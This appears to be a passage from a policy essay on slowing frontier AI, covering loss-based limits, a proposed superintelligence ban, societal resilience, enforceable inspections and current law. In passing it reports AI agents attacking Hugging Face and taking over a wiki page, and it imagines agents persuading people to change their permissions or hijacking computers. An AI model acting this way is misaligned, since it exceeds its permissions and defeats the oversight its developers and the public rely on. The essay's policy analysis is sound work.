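N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token before seeing it. A lower loss means better prediction. At a loss of 0.69, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 50%. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Companies would commit not to cross an agreed limit until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

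The measure needs an adjustment before companies can share it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. The model that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens has a loss per token of 0.90, while the one that splits it into 1,700 has a loss per token of 0.69 and appears to have reached the danger zone. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

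Other problems are harder to fix. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a reply to Davidmanheim, objects that a company could raise its measured loss without giving up the abilities it cares about, and that a limit on pretraining would leave post-training unrestricted. Researchers would also keep finding better algorithms, so models could improve suddenly once the limit was lifted. He adds that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. This last objection is the most serious, because without such evidence a slowdown has no clear end.

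Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power, which would also restrict experiments. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is a better basis for a limit than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) shared the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

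Another question is who should decide whether to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Companies have slowed down voluntarily, but they can also choose to resume. OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports a delay at Anthropic.

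Mandatory bars would fix that, but they depend on governments. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX quickly backed Amodei's call, while the White House pushed back. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI eventually, but says nobody has worked out what this would mean in practice. He warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody does so soon.

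A slowdown is the easiest of the rival proposals to combine with safe design. It would give LawZero time to build and test its Predictor. If it applied to every company, it would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of choosing a safer but less capable system.

### Prohibition until scientists agree

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning.

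Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, because the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely that would kill far fewer people. A ban also doesn't require anyone to know in advance which design is safe.

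Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would work as follows:

- It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.
- It would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

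The limit on chips makes secret training slow. If each H100 does 10^15 useful operations a second, which is generous, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations. They would reach 10^22 in about a week, so small violations would be much harder to detect.

The research restrictions exist because a fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a training run at the limit in three years will achieve as much as one 27 times as large would today. If it becomes ten times as efficient each year, the factor is 1,000. Governments would therefore have to restrict ideas as well as chips, although ideas are far easier to hide.

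Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information, and creating some openings for authoritarian control. They also say the political will doesn't exist yet. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Leicht objects to pausing because countries might resume later from a worse position.

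A ban like this could also block the safe designs it is meant to allow time for. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, used about four times as much computing as the agreement would allow. LawZero has to train its Predictor from scratch, so a version as capable as today's leading models would probably exceed the limit too. An exemption could solve this, but officials would have to judge the design before anyone had tested it at full size. Without an exemption or something similar, it is hard to see how scientists could reach the consensus that would end the ban.

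### A society that can withstand more

Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to determine how quickly AI affects society, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a resilient hospital can treat patients for a week without its computers, and a resilient water company can operate its valves by hand. Such measures help against both criminals and misaligned AI. They don't depend on a correct forecast of superintelligence, and a country can adopt them without waiting for its rivals.

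Resilience also requires people to find out what went wrong elsewhere. Kahn reports that OpenAI failed to disclose that its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and 400 other scientists called for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

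The main weakness of this approach is that recovery takes time and requires people to remain in control. A hospital can restore its records after one attack, but not if the attacker keeps returning. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Slow adoption of AI gives limited protection, because attackers can use AI against a hospital that hasn't adopted it.

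Safe design applies before something goes wrong and resilience applies after, so they compete only for money and attention. Resilience also protects against systems whose developers ignore every design rule.

### A design that comes too late, or a fault that comes too soon

One argument against waiting for a safe design is that it may arrive too late. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, the year the AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best human AI researchers. Even if a safe design arrives in time, companies may not adopt it. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. A guardrail is more likely to be adopted than a complete replacement, since companies could add it to the models they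 already sell.

Waiting for faults has a different weakness. It works only if people notice and survive the first serious fault. OpenAI's staff had warnings weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but did not prevent it. Amodei thinks that more capable agents with a similar degree of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. Whether waiting is safe depends crucially on how much time will pass between the first visible fault of a given kind and the first irreversible one, which is unknown. Correction may be enough if the gap is years, but if it is weeks, safety must already be built in.

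In an open letter published by Transformer on 8 October, Bengio (2026) asked employees of the leading AI companies who truly prioritise safety to leave. He argued that safety work there does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the claims that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement before China and that each company must get there before its less responsible rivals. He cited as a precedent the American offer in 1946 to place atomic weapons under international control, which collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

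Bengio has an interest in the outcome, since he founded LawZero and says it is short of time and of people like his readers. But he grants that employees have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders don't have. If the most careful employees leave, less careful ones may make the decisions. If they stay, though, their presence may reassure the public more than their work reduces the danger.

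Staying at an AI company can be uncomfortable. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best, but says it has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the month after Bengio's letter, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back. This is a good reason for careful people to stay at the leading companies, provided they can actually delay a model, but it is an equally good reason to build a different kind of system elsewhere. Benton chose another course a few weeks before the letter, leaving Anthropic's safety team to join METR,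 where he could help check the companies from outside.

### What an inspector could check

A law that prohibited AI "with goals of its own" would be almost impossible to enforce, because people can only infer a model's goals from its behaviour. An enforceable rule would have to cover things an inspector can examine. The table applies this test to three requirements from the designs in earlier sections.

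| Requirement | Evidence an inspector could ask for | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developers never reward or select a model for what its deployed outputs cause | Reward code, training logs and the reasons for keeping each version | Staff favour versions that customers like and record another reason |
| An agent cannot change its permissions, grader or logs | Attempts by outside testers to change them, and a proof for the code that grants permissions | The agent persuades a person or another agent to make the change |
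| A separate check comes before any consequential action | Trials with harmful proposals planted among ordinary ones | The planner and the checker share a blind spot |

The second requirement is the easiest to enforce, because it concerns ordinary software. Enforcing the first requires access to the whole training process, which Amodei's embedded evaluators would have. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But evaluators who depend on a company's permission can see only what it allows. OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded the question of how the agents' behaviour arose in training, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's strongest evidence. A law would therefore have to give inspectors a right of access and a regulator to whom they could report findings they may not publish.

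Lawmakers would also have to decide how specific to make the rules. If they required Scientist AI by name, they would commit every company to a system that nobody has built, and perhaps shut out a better one. If they set only a maximum risk of catastrophe, companies could choose any design, but nobody can measure such a small risk with tests. A compromise would be to require a safety case for each new model and let developers use verified features of the design as evidence. The harder it is to test for a danger, the more such features should count. This compromise would fit into Pachocki's safety bars without forcing every company to use the same architecture.

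### What the law requires now

The main laws on advanced AI regulate what developers assess and report, but let them choose the architecture. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by simulating attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents. Neither law requires a predictor without goals, a proof of safety, or a separation between planning and action.

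The European act comes closest to a design requirement in its rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job. These rules, which do not apply yet, require developers to build the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. But a company could meet them with many architectures.

The US government has intervened more directly, though based on what models can do. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. According to The Straits Times, recent legislative efforts would go further and suspend AI progress until federal oversight is in place. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of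 the Rings*.
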